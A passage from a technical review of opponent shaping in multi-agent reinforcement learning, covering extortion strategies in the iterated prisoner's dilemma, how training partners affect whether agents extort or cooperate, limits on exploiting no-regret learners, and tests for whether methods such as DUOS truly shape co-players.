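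The Reciprocator updates its estimate of normal behaviour slowly, using data from many earlier episodes, so a co-player cannot quickly make bad behaviour count as normal. But the designer must choose how much weight to give the extra reward. When two Reciprocators play each other, this reward also changes the original game somewhat, because it gives both additional reasons to cooperate.

### When value estimates mislead

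All three methods can fail if the estimates are wrong. Getting the sign of B's advantage wrong is the most damaging error. In the first row of the four-case table, it would change A's modified advantage for returning B's help from +0.5 to −1.5, so A would learn to punish cooperation. Noise also causes harm, because Advantage Alignment multiplies two estimates and errors in the accumulated past affect every later step. Without shared random seeds, rewards in Trust-and-Split dropped to the greedy level, which shows how much the method depends on good estimates.

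A second danger is that the co-player's learning may not follow its value estimates. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA cannot shape such a co-player. A fixed program, for example, does not change however much A rewards or punishes it. An agent trained to reciprocate can still protect itself within an episode by defecting against a program that always defects, but this has no effect on what the program learns. Zhou and colleagues point out that LOQA had been shown to shape only other LOQA agents in self-play, whereas their own experiments included naive learners that updated alongside the Reciprocator.

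Even a co-player that follows its values may learn too slowly. The softmax model treats a change in values as an immediate change in behaviour. In the original two-round game with p = 0.5 and k = 0, suppose B uses a step size of 0.05. Returning B's help in one episode lowers A's reward by 0.5 in that episode and raises it by 0.2 in each later episode, as long as the effect on B lasts. A therefore needs three more episodes for a net gain. The modified advantage is the same whether or not those episodes take place, so a designer has to check separately that the interaction lasts long enough.

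The co-player's reward may also be unknown. In self-play, an agent can use its own reward function to estimate its co-player's values, and in a simulation the designer can supply the rewards directly. Duque and colleagues made the item values in their negotiation game public because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over PPO. Outside such settings, A has to infer what B wants. If A guesses wrong and B dislikes what A intends as a reward, B learns to avoid the actions A is trying to encourage.

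This requirement applies mainly to training. The language models of Piche and colleagues needed each other's advantages while learning, but afterwards acted only on their own observations. A designer could therefore train a reciprocal policy in simulation, then use it with unfamiliar co-players without access to their rewards. The policy should still give these co-players a reason to cooperate if they want roughly the same things as the co-players it trained with and have enough time to learn from its responses.

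## Choosing training partners: extortion and cooperation

An agent that correctly credits its effect on other learners gets better at influencing them, but this does not make it fair. In the two-round game, the same calculation that leads A to return B's favours leads it to return only slightly more than half of them, because that is enough to keep B helping. The co-players an agent meets in training largely determine whether it settles on unequal terms like these or on equal ones.

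### What an extortion policy does

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can unilaterally enforce an unequal division of the gains. With the payoffs used here (1, −1, 2 and 0 for CC, CD, DC and DD), one such policy cooperates with probability 0.8 after the co-player cooperates and never after the co-player defects.

Suppose the co-player cooperates in a share q of all rounds. In the long run, the extorter then cooperates in a share 0.8q. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so the average payoffs per round are

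$$s_{\text{extorter}}=2q-0.8q=1.2q,\qquad s_{\text{co-player}}=2(0.8q)-q=0.6q$$

The extorter earns exactly twice as much as its co-player, whatever rule the co-player uses to decide when to cooperate. The co-player earns 0.6 per round if it always cooperates and 0 if it always defects, so it does best to cooperate every time.

Press and Dyson's general relation is

$$s_{\text{extorter}}-P=\chi\,(s_{\text{co-player}}-P)$$

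where P is the payoff for mutual defection (0 here) and χ is the extortion factor. For each χ, Meulemans and colleagues give a family of policies that enforce this relation with the payoffs used here. The simplest member cooperates with probability c = (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1) after the co-player cooperates and never otherwise. The table shows the payoffs when the co-player always cooperates.

| Extortion factor χ | c | Extorter's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
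|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

In general, the payoffs are (2 − c)q and (2c − 1)q. These are the same as the returns in the two-round game, with c in place of k and q in place of p. The policy with k = 0.6 found in that game is therefore extortionate, with a factor of 7.

A naive learner gives in because it treats the extorter as fixed, and refusing a fixed extorter is a mistake. A co-player that knows the extorter can change may do better by holding out. If it refuses to cooperate until c is at least 0.95, the extorter can accept and earn 1.05, or insist on its own terms and earn nothing. Press and Dyson likewise wrote in their abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), that only a player with "a theory of mind about his opponent" can do better than accept, and that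 the game then becomes an ultimatum game.

Extorters also do badly with each other. If each cooperates only 0.8 times as often as the other, both rates must fall to zero. An extorter that could recognise other extorters might avoid this, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that the advantage would be short-lived, because other strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition.

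### Naive partners and learning-aware partners

Meulemans and colleagues used memory-one policies and exact gradients to study how training partners affect the outcome. A learning-aware agent maximised its total return over a series of gradient steps taken by a naive learner, while keeping its own policy fixed throughout the series.

Agents that trained only with naive learners learned to extort them, even when they started out always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues fitted the Press–Dyson formula to 64 of the trained policies and found a close match, whereas random policies fitted poorly. They did not expect an exact match, because their agents also earn rewards while the co-player is still learning and the formula covers only long-run averages.

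They then took agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other, and both became cooperative. The formulas above suggest why. An agent facing an extorter with a factor of 2 gains 0.6 per unit increase in its own rate of cooperation. When both agents are extorters, each gives the other this incentive, so the ordinary policy gradient makes both cooperate more.

In a mixed group, where every agent trained with both naive learners and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate with each other. Their gradient was a weighted sum of two parts, one from each kind of partner. Playing naive learners pushed them from defection towards extortion, while playing other learning-aware agents pushed them from extortion towards cooperation. LOLA agents with a short look-ahead get both effects from one simulated co-player, which starts as a copy of a learning-aware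 agent and then learns naively.

Always defecting is not an equilibrium in the mixed group. Meulemans and colleagues calculated the gradient for an agent that always defects and found that it raises the probability of cooperating in one situation, after the agent defected and its co-player cooperated. Cooperating then rewards a naive learner for having cooperated, which teaches it to cooperate again. Agents that started close to pure defection first learned to shape the naive learners in this way. They later learned to cooperate in the opening round, and cooperation among themselves then rose quickly.

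Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in this group either, because an agent can shape naive learners faster by departing from it. The resulting policies still cooperate fully with each other, but the naive learners continue to get a worse deal. How fairly an agent treats its equals is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat a less sophisticated learner.

### Why learning-aware agents alone keep defecting

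A group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because, although its members can account for other agents' learning, none of them can observe any. Each agent updates only after a meta-episode, so all policies stay fixed during it. An agent's actions still affect its co-players' next update, but that update falls outside the trajectory from which the agent learns.

For the same reason, longer episodes did not help A in the two-round game. They help only if a co-player's behaviour changes within the episode.

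This is consistent with the experiment in which two extorters learned to cooperate. While training with naive partners, those agents had already learned to reward cooperation, so each could gain within a single episode by cooperating more. Agents that start by defecting unconditionally have no such incentive.

### From naive partners to self-play

Lu and colleagues had already used this difference in starting points when they trained M-FOS against itself. They found independent learning between two M-FOS agents unstable and highly dependent on initialisation, so they had each agent play a naive learner with probability λ and another M-FOS agent otherwise. Over training, λ falls from 1 to 0, slowly enough for the agents to stay close to their best play against the current mixture of opponents.

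The idea comes from the tracing procedure in game theory, in which players start with a shared guess about how others will behave and then repeatedly adapt to each other. The guess determines which of many equilibria they reach. In M-FOS, the naive learner serves as this guess.

Two M-FOS agents trained this way averaged −1.01 per step in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives −1, and most of their final policies resembled tit-for-tat. In Chicken, two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01, while two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because they kept crashing. In the Coin Game, M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each in self-play, compared with 4.25 for two naive learners.

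The schedule and the permanent mixture both use naive learners to get agents out of defection. In the permanent mixture, naive learners continue to reward agents for reciprocating. Under the schedule, this reward disappears once λ reaches 0, and mutual defection becomes an equilibrium again. Lu and colleagues' agents kept cooperating after this point, but their experiment used exact returns, and noisier training could make cooperation harder to sustain. The permanent mixture, however, also keeps rewarding agents for extorting naive learners.

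### Learning within an episode

Both approaches need separate naive learners that update their weights while another agent watches. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes this need. A sequence model, such as Shaper's recurrent network, can adapt through its memory while its weights stay fixed. If an agent adapts this way within an episode, its partner's actions and their effect on the agent's later behaviour belong to the same trajectory. The partner can then use standard reinforcement learning to learn how to influence that adaptation.

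Weis and colleagues used the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and episodes of 100 rounds. A learning agent played another learning agent in half of its episodes and a fixed memory-one policy in the other half. Each such policy had five probabilities, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Agents had to infer who their co-player was from the history of play alone. Each learning agent therefore had two roles. It adapted quickly within an episode, which let others shape it, and its weights changed slowly between episodes, which let it learn to shape others.

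They tested two learning algorithms, with 10 random seeds each. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method in which each agent treats its co-players as part of the environment. The other was their own Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. To choose an action a after history x, a PPI agent simulates 15 further rounds with this network, estimates the action's value $\hat Q$, and adjusts the predicted probability p:

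$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto p(a\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat Q(x,a)\big)$$

The network first learned from 200,000 games between random memory-one policies. In each of 30 training phases, the agent then played 20,000 new games, and Weis and colleagues retrained the network on all the games so far.

Both algorithms learned to cooperate in the mixed pool. To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents separately on each part of the process:

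| Training | Result with PPI | Result with A2C |
|---|---|---|
| Only against random fixed policies | Agent finds the best response within an episode | Same |
| New agent against a frozen copy of that agent | New agent extorts it and earns about 0.9 per round | New agent earns about 1.25 per round |
| Two of these extorters against each other | Both become more cooperative | Cooperation at first, then a return to defection in some runs |

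These results match the three findings of Meulemans and colleagues, except that adaptation within an episode replaces a naive learner's weight updates. The match is closer for PPI than for A2C. Because the A2C agent's games were irregular, Weis and colleagues suspect that it found a complicated strategy that exploits weaknesses of its particular partner. The PPI agent's behaviour looked more like ordinary extortion. It earned more than its partner but slightly less than the 1 per round that each agent gets from mutual cooperation, because the total reward was smaller.

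The A2C runs that returned to defection also show the risk of removing all other partners after agents have learned extortion. A2C agents did converge to cooperation in the full mixture, where random fixed policies remained in the pool. Weis and colleagues found that, partway through training in the mixture, agents with either algorithm tried to extort each other early in an episode and cooperated more afterwards. They mostly defected if the co-player turned out to be a fixed policy that did not reciprocate.

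#### Two changes that bring defection back

Weis and colleagues then removed the fixed policies, so that agents trained only with another learning agent. Under both algorithms, the agents ended in mutual defection. For PPI, this test also replaced the network's initial training data with games of random actions, so either change could have caused the defection. A2C had no such initial training, so its result is better evidence that the change of partners was the cause.

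A further test used the same mixture, but agents were told at the start of each episode who they were playing. An agent received its partner's probabilities if the partner was a fixed policy, and a vector of zeros if it was another learner. Agents trained with either algorithm defected again. They no longer needed to infer anything about their partner, so they had no reason to learn to adapt during an episode. This information also let them learn separate behaviour for other learners, which makes this test similar to the one without fixed policies.

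Over a long game with these payoffs, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7% of the random policies, so these policies do not simply teach agents to cooperate. Mutual extortion is a plausible alternative explanation for cooperation between learners. Uncertainty about the partner could also contribute, since an agent that might be facing a reciprocator has reason to cooperate early, and another learner has reason to act like a reciprocator to encourage this. The separate tests show that extortion can lead to cooperation, but they do not measure how much of the cooperation in the full mixture comes from it.

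#### Beyond the iterated prisoner's dilemma

All these experiments used the same two-player game and recurrent networks with 128 hidden units. Every episode lasted 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues consider long enough for such small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable agent might count the rounds and defect near the end, which would give its partner a reason to defect earlier.

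Varied partners are also unusually easy to create for this game, because five random numbers are enough to produce policies that forgive, retaliate or exploit. In a game like CleanUp, an agent with random weights would mostly wander, and its co-players would learn little from playing with it. Training there would need partners that are both competent and varied, and nobody has shown how varied they must be.

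Weis and colleagues did not test foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, but suggest that the result could extend to them because these models already adapt to context and learn from diverse behaviour. The language models of Piche and colleagues also adapt to context, but learned to play greedily when trained with copies of themselves using a standard method. The ability to adapt is therefore not enough without suitable training partners.

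### How much can an agent extract from a learner?

A separate line of theory concerns how well a player can do if it knows its co-player's learning algorithm. The planning player is called the "optimiser" and the other the "learner". Much of this work assumes a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on. Regret is the extra reward the learner would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, with the optimiser's actions unchanged.

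The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser can earn per round if it publicly commits to a fixed policy, which may be random, and the learner chooses its best response. In the two-round game, A would commit to returning half of B's favours, or very slightly more to make sure that B helps, so A's Stackelberg value is 1.5 per episode.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value against a no-regret learner. It also proves that the optimiser cannot earn more in the long run if the game is constant-sum, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner satisfies a stricter condition called no swap regret. In the two-round game, B has only two actions, so A cannot average more than 1.5 against a no-regret B over a long series. The 20-episode plan found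 earlier averages 1.42 against a B that takes gradient steps.

Naive learners in opponent-shaping experiments do not always have this protection. The one that M-FOS exploited in the iterated prisoner's dilemma earned less than it would have by always defecting, so it had substantial regret.

#### A game that beats the benchmark

With three or more actions, even a no-regret learner can be vulnerable. Many common algorithms are "mean-based", meaning that they rarely choose an action whose total past reward is well below that of another. Deng and colleagues give this example, with the optimiser's payoff first and ε a small positive number:

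| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner chooses Right. It cannot achieve this by committing to Bottom, because the learner would then choose Middle. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, ε is 0.01, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, whose total reaches 5, while Middle's total falls to −500 and Right's stays at 0. The optimiser then switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead within a few rounds, and Middle takes the rest of the game to climb back to 0, so the learner chooses Right almost until the end. The optimiser earns nothing in the first half and nearly 1,000 in the second, or about 1 per round over the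 whole game.

A learner with no swap regret would avoid this. Swap regret measures how much more the learner would have earned if, for each action, it had switched to the best single alternative every time it played that action. In the example, the learner would have earned 1 more in every round where it chose Right if it had chosen Middle, so its swap regret is close to 500, even though no single action would have done much better over the whole game.

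*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that this protection is necessary in general. For any learning algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which an optimiser can earn more than the Stackelberg value, by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of play. The game may be artificial, since the construction gives the optimiser 2^N actions when the learner has N.

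An optimiser that faces several no-regret learners may not be able to guarantee its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners where the optimiser earns less than this value. The optimiser can still guarantee a related value, which is calculated by allowing the learners to coordinate their responses.

#### The best plan is hard to compute

An optimiser that fully knows the game and the learner may still be unable to find its best plan. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) considered a learner that uses multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm that raises an action's probability exponentially with its past rewards. They proved that no efficient algorithm can always come close to the best sequence of actions against this learner unless P = NP, meaning that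 every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The shortfall per round does not shrink as the game gets longer.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to a broad class of mean-based learners. The problem stays hard even if the optimiser may randomise in every round and only has to compete with the best sequence that doesn't randomise. In zero-sum games, by contrast, the optimiser can respond to the learner's current probabilities in each round and fall short of the best possible total payoff by no more than the learner's regret.

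These proofs offer an individual learner little protection. They concern specially constructed games whose number of actions grows with the length of play, and they rule out only a general method for finding nearly optimal plans. In the three-action game above, one well-timed switch is enough to exploit the learner. Researchers have also found efficient methods for special cases, including auctions in which a seller can extract almost all the gains from a mean-based buyer.

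A more practical obstacle for the optimiser is not knowing the learner's payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis describe earlier work on games in which such an optimiser needs exponentially many rounds to find its Stackelberg strategy against mean-based learners. A polynomial number is enough against learners with no swap regret. Having no swap regret, which helps protect a learner from exploitation, can therefore also make the learner easier for an optimiser to understand.

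### When people are the learners

People also adjust to how others treat them, and they can give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played computer programs that used either extortionate or generous policies of the kind Press and Dyson discovered. Extortion earned the programs more than generosity did when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had learned how the programs behaved, they cooperated about equally often with both kinds. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

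These programs followed fixed rules. An agent trained to shape learners could choose when to be generous and when to exploit, as M-FOS did with naive learners. The experiments with people did not test this. Lu and colleagues suggest that M-FOS could shape recommendation systems, trading models and "any system trained on real-world data". Many such systems learn from people's behaviour and influence it, so shaping them could affect people indirectly.

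Researchers acknowledge both uses. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes opponent shaping as a way to bring about cooperation but also to extort others. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*, includes both possibilities in its title.

The usual defence of shaping is that reciprocity depends on the same skill as extortion. An agent that ignores its influence on others' learning has no reason to return a favour at the end of an episode. Khan and colleagues point out that shaping has improved both collective and individual outcomes. Even an extorted co-player can be better off than under mutual defection.

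But this defence does not settle how the players divide the gains. The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues stopped extorting a partner only when they could not shape it within a meta-episode. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes "unbending" strategies, which resist extortion and so can foster fairness. People may resist too, but only if they recognise the extortion and can bear the consequences of refusing. If an agent trains only with partners that give in, its reward does not train it to offer people better terms.

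## Testing whether an agent influences others' learning

An agent that earns a lot against a learning co-player has not necessarily shaped it. The agent may play a good fixed strategy, or the co-player may have been easy to exploit from the start. Five tests help to separate the possible explanations, and it makes sense to run them in this order:

| Test | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Freeze the agent's policy while the co-player keeps learning | The agent's final policy alone produces the result |
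| Freeze the co-player's policy | The co-player was exploitable without any learning |
| Swap in co-players with other learning rules or learning rates | The agent can influence only one particular learner |
| Pair agents from different training runs | Agents cooperate only through habits they formed together |
| Train an exploiter against the finished agent | The agent does well only because its co-players missed its weaknesses |

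DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping) shows what several of these tests can reveal. Hong Jun Lee and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*.

### How DUOS learns an update rule

DUOS learns its update formula, whereas researchers derived LOLA's by hand. DUOS uses two neural networks. One is the agent's policy, and the other is a rule that changes the policy after every episode of 20 rounds. For each situation (the opening round, or a given outcome of the previous round), the rule receives how often the situation arose, how often the co-player then cooperated, the agent's probability of cooperating, and the agent's average reward. The rule also receives the agent's payoffs and keeps a memory of earlier episodes. It outputs a change of at most 1 in the log-odds of cooperating in each situation, so a single update can raise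 a probability from 50% to about 73%. After training, DUOS needs no access to its co-player's parameters, policy, rewards or learning rule.

A lifetime is a meta-episode in which DUOS also updates after every episode. It starts with a random policy, so whatever the agent learns during a lifetime comes from the rule. Training adjusts the rule's parameters η to maximise

$$\mathcal J(\eta)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{100}w_k V_k\right],\qquad w_k=\frac14\sum_{h\ge k}\frac{1}{h+1},\quad h\in\{10,25,50,100\}$$

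$V_k$ is the agent's expected reward per round after k updates, against the policy its co-player has by then. The weights average the agent's performance over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates. The starting policy gets about 16 times as much weight as the last one, which favours rules that learn quickly.

One could train the rule by differentiating this sum through all 100 updates of both players, but small differences can grow with every update. If each update enlarged a difference by 10%, it would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 updates. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the rule's outputs during training and checking which noisy updates led to better results. If $\tilde y_k$ is the noisy update after episode k and $\mathcal H_k$ is the history so far, its contribution to the gradient is

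$$\hat g_k=(G_k-b_k)\,\nabla_\eta\log\bar\pi_\eta(\tilde y_k\mid\mathcal H_k),\qquad G_k=\sum_{j>k}w_jV_j$$

Here $\bar\pi_\eta$ is the probability density of the noisy update. The baseline $b_k$ is the average of $G_k$ in three other lifetimes with the same starting policies. The estimator is an ordinary policy gradient in which the "action" is a policy update. The credit for an update covers the rest of the lifetime, so it includes the learning-mediated effect without differentiating through the game or either player's learning. But the estimate is noisy, and each training step uses 128 lifetimes for every type of co-player. Training also requires a simulator that has access to both players' policies.

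DUOS first trains with copies of itself (40%), naive learners (40%), and two fixed programs, one that almost always cooperates and one that almost always defects (10% each). Six more rounds add exploiters, networks trained to earn as much as possible against the current rule.

### Freezing the agent

The tests of DUOS use a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. DUOS and a naive learner start by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end of a 50-episode lifetime, the naive learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

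Lee and colleagues then took DUOS's final policy from each lifetime and held it fixed from the first episode against the same naive learner, which began with the same policy as before. The naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds.

| | DUOS keeps updating | DUOS's final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation, last episode | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round, last episode | 4.39 | 1.37 |
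| DUOS's reward per round, whole lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Naive learner's reward per round, whole lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The final policy therefore cannot explain the naive learner's cooperation, which must depend on the policies DUOS played earlier. The final policy mostly defects, so a learner facing it from the beginning unsurprisingly learns to defect, but a different fixed policy might still have produced cooperation. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained fixed policies to steer learners towards favourable outcomes, and these policies influenced both artificial learners and people. A frozen agent may therefore still be influencing a co-player that keeps changing.

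The payoffs are a further check. A co-player can always earn at least 1 per round by defecting, so a fixed policy can average at most 4.33 against a co-player that has found its best response. DUOS averaged slightly more than 4.33 in the last episode, and the naive learner averaged less than 1 over the whole lifetime. This suggests that DUOS gained from changing its policy faster than the learner could adapt, as M-FOS did. The evidence would be stronger if the best fixed policy that training can find did clearly worse against the same learner.

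Another useful control would replay DUOS's recorded sequence of policies to naive learners with different starting policies. If they ended up cooperating just as much, DUOS would be following a schedule that works on most learners without needing to respond to each one.

### Freezing the co-player

If an agent does just as well against a co-player that never updates, its score doesn't depend on the co-player's learning. In the two-round game, reciprocating in the first episode lowers A's score by 0.5 if B never updates, but raises it by 0.3 over two episodes if B learns. The difference, 0.8, is the learning-mediated effect found earlier.

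Freezing a co-player's learning partway through an evaluation tests whether the agent detects the change. When Khan and colleagues froze naive learners after two episodes, Shaper defected against those that were defecting when frozen and exploited those that were cooperating, although it had not been trained against co-players that stopped learning. The Good Shepherd's fixed policy could not adjust in this way.

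An experienced agent may also win just because its co-player is a beginner. To test this, Khan and colleagues took one agent from a trained pair of naive learners, fixed its policy and let a new naive learner train against it. The experienced agent earned 6.3 per episode in IPD in the Matrix, compared with Shaper's 22.4, so experience alone explains little of Shaper's score in that game.

### Other learners and other training runs

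A shaper's success may depend on how fast its training partners learned. In the tests, DUOS succeeded against a naive learner that takes steps two and a half times as large as the fastest one in training, which shows some ability to generalise. But the test learner and the training partner both follow exact gradients. A harder test would use co-players that learn from samples, explore more or follow a different learning rule.

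Garcia Segura and colleagues varied how often their language-model co-players initially cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, from about 25% to 75%, and trained a new shaper for each starting policy. Every shaper earned at least 3.95 per round. This shows that the training method works for different co-players, but not that a trained shaper can handle an unfamiliar one.

Agents that cooperate with copies of themselves also need to be tested with agents trained separately, because agents that train together can develop habits that fail with other partners. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) warns that independently trained agents, even if both are disposed to cooperate, may follow incompatible norms for choosing between mutually beneficial outcomes, such as different standards of fairness.

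Two copies of DUOS both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% towards the end. Pairs from different training runs behaved similarly, so the cooperation did not depend on a convention private to one run. However, the agents all shared the same code, training partners and payoffs, and the prisoner's dilemma has an obvious fair outcome, which many bargaining problems lack.

The training objective also limits what self-play can show about self-interested agents. When DUOS trains with a copy of itself, each copy receives credit for the average of both returns, so the rule learns what is best for the pair, which in this game is mutual cooperation. This objective is reasonable if the designer expects the rule to meet copies of itself. But cooperation under this objective does not show that two agents trained separately on their own rewards would learn to cooperate.

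### Training an exploiter

An exploiter searches for weaknesses that ordinary co-players may miss. Lee and colleagues trained exploiters that could see DUOS's current policy before choosing their own. Exploitability is how much more an exploiter earns per round against DUOS than a reference strategy does. The reference strategy is random play in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

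Training with exploiters reduced DUOS's exploitability in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144, with an improvement in all ten runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fell from 0.106 to 0.078, but only three of five runs improved and the difference could be due to chance. These figures are lower bounds because a larger or longer-trained exploiter might find a better strategy.

A rule can earn a higher score than another and still be more exploitable. In a version of Chicken that gives both players 0 after a crash, a rule trained on Chicken earned 2.11 per round, while the rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma earned 1.81. But the rule trained on Chicken had an exploitability of 0.885, compared with 0.020 for the other. The Chicken rule had learned to swerve when its co-player went straight, which avoids crashes but lets an aggressive co-player take the larger payoff every time.

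### A good rank without shaping

The Coin Game has too many states to specify a separate policy change for each, so DUOS uses a simpler rule there. The agent takes a policy-gradient step but multiplies each action's contribution by a number between −1 and 1, which depends on the coin each player last picked up. After training, all the multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00, so the rule was almost the same as an ordinary policy gradient.

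DUOS finished third of five in the Coin Game and had the highest self-play score of the tournament entrants. It did both without a rule that shaped other agents' learning, so neither a respectable rank nor a good self-play score is evidence of shaping.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the simpler form of the rule is too restrictive. That can't fully explain the lack of cooperation, because a variant with the same form, trained only in self-play, earned 0.075 per step with a copy of itself, compared with 0.014 for the original. The training partners must also have made a difference.

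### What a tournament measures

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in a tournament for each of five games. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. The table compares its rank by average reward with the number of co-players it outscored head-to-head.

| Game | DUOS's rank by average reward | Co-players it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1st of 9 | 2 of 8 |
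| Matching pennies | 2nd of 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Chicken | 3rd of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 5th of 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Coin Game | 3rd of 5 | 2 of 4 |

DUOS came first overall in the prisoner's dilemma, although most of its co-players earned slightly more than it did in their head-to-head matches. In Stag Hunt it outscored every co-player head-to-head but came fifth overall. An agent can outscore a co-player there only by hunting hare while the other hunts stag, which gives up the larger reward for hunting stag together. Counting head-to-head wins therefore penalises cooperation. Average reward is a better measure for most purposes, but it depends on which other agents take part.

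Much of DUOS's lead in the prisoner's dilemma comes from its pairing with the naive learner, against which it earned 3.96 per round. Without that pairing, DUOS would still rank first, but its lead over LOLA would shrink from 0.22 to about 0.10.

To combine the games, Lee and colleagues rescale each game's results so that the best entrant scores 1 and the worst 0. Among the four agents that played all five games, DUOS has the highest average at 0.815, followed by Shaper at 0.713, M-FOS at 0.614 and the naive learner at 0.391. Because of the rescaling, the average depends on which agents enter. When Shaper joined the Chicken tournament, DUOS dropped from first to third. The naive learner's average reward fell from 1.64 to 1.53, but its rescaled score rose from 0.20 to 0.87 because the best entrants' rewards fell further.

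The same problem affects the best-known tournaments of this kind, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Tit-for-tat won them. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the surviving programs 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and one rival won 31%. When each move had a 1% chance of coming out wrong, a different program won. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, none of the original programs finished above 16th.

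Differences in the agents' information also make the DUOS tournament harder to interpret. In the matrix games, M-FOS, the naive learner and the Reciprocator received their co-player's policy after each episode. The Reciprocator also played 2,048 unscored practice episodes before every update. LOLA knew both players' payoffs but had to estimate its co-player's policy from observed actions. Shaper and COALA-PG had only their own history, and DUOS had its own history and payoffs. The result is more impressive because DUOS used less information than several rivals. However, M-FOS and Shaper had trained only with naive learners, while DUOS had also trained with copies of itself, fixed strategies and exploiters, so the ranking reflects differences in training partners as well as algorithms.

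### What the failed reproductions imply

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked their versions of existing methods against the published results. For almost all of these checks, they wrote down what would count as success before running them.

| Method | Result of the checks | Part in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| LOQA | 1 of 3 runs passed with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the released code's settings | Left out |
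| Advantage Alignment | 0 of 6 runs passed | Left out |
| COALA-PG (reconstruction) | Exploited naive learners, but did not learn to cooperate in a mixed group | Prisoner's dilemma only |
| Reciprocator | 0 of 8 runs passed with the published formula, 8 of 8 with the released code | Entered with the released code |
| Shaper | Passed in matching pennies, fell slightly short in the prisoner's dilemma | All five games |
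| M-FOS | Passed in the matrix games, did better than published in the Coin Game | All five games |

The failures to reproduce LOQA and Advantage Alignment each concern one result, the tit-for-tat-like policy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. This result is hard to reproduce from the published material, but it may still be correct. The Advantage Alignment paper does not state its payoffs, and no code is available for that experiment, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code and tried two sets of payoffs. The two failures are not independent, because the tests shared code and, as Duque and colleagues showed, the methods' shaping terms differ only by a scaling factor.

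Neither failure is much evidence about results in other settings. The language models of Piche and colleagues became greedy without Advantage Alignment's extra term, which is direct evidence that the term matters in their games. The tournament did not include LOQA or Advantage Alignment, so it cannot show whether DUOS is better than either.

COALA-PG finished last in the prisoner's dilemma, with 1.54 per round, behind even the naive learner's 1.64. This is weak evidence about the original method, because no released code exists and the reconstruction that played had trained only with naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues' main finding was that learning-aware agents cooperate after training in a mixed group, and the tournament did not test an agent trained that way. The failed attempt to reproduce mixed training is more relevant to their claim, but a single reconstruction cannot show whether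 the fault lies in the original result or in a missing detail.

In its reproduction check, COALA-PG exploited naive learners even faster than the original. But in the tournament it had hardly any advantage, earning 2.02 against a naive learner's 1.93. The cause is unclear because the learner, the episode length and the number of episodes had all changed, but a shaper can evidently lose most of its influence when conditions change.

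The Reciprocator's published formula and released code behave differently, which matters for anyone who wants to implement it. Its Coin Game check also shows why controls are necessary. The check tested whether a naive learner would pick up more coins of its own colour when playing with a Reciprocator. All four runs passed, but so did one of two control runs without a Reciprocator, so the check could not show whether the Reciprocator had any influence.

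### Testing for influence that nobody intended

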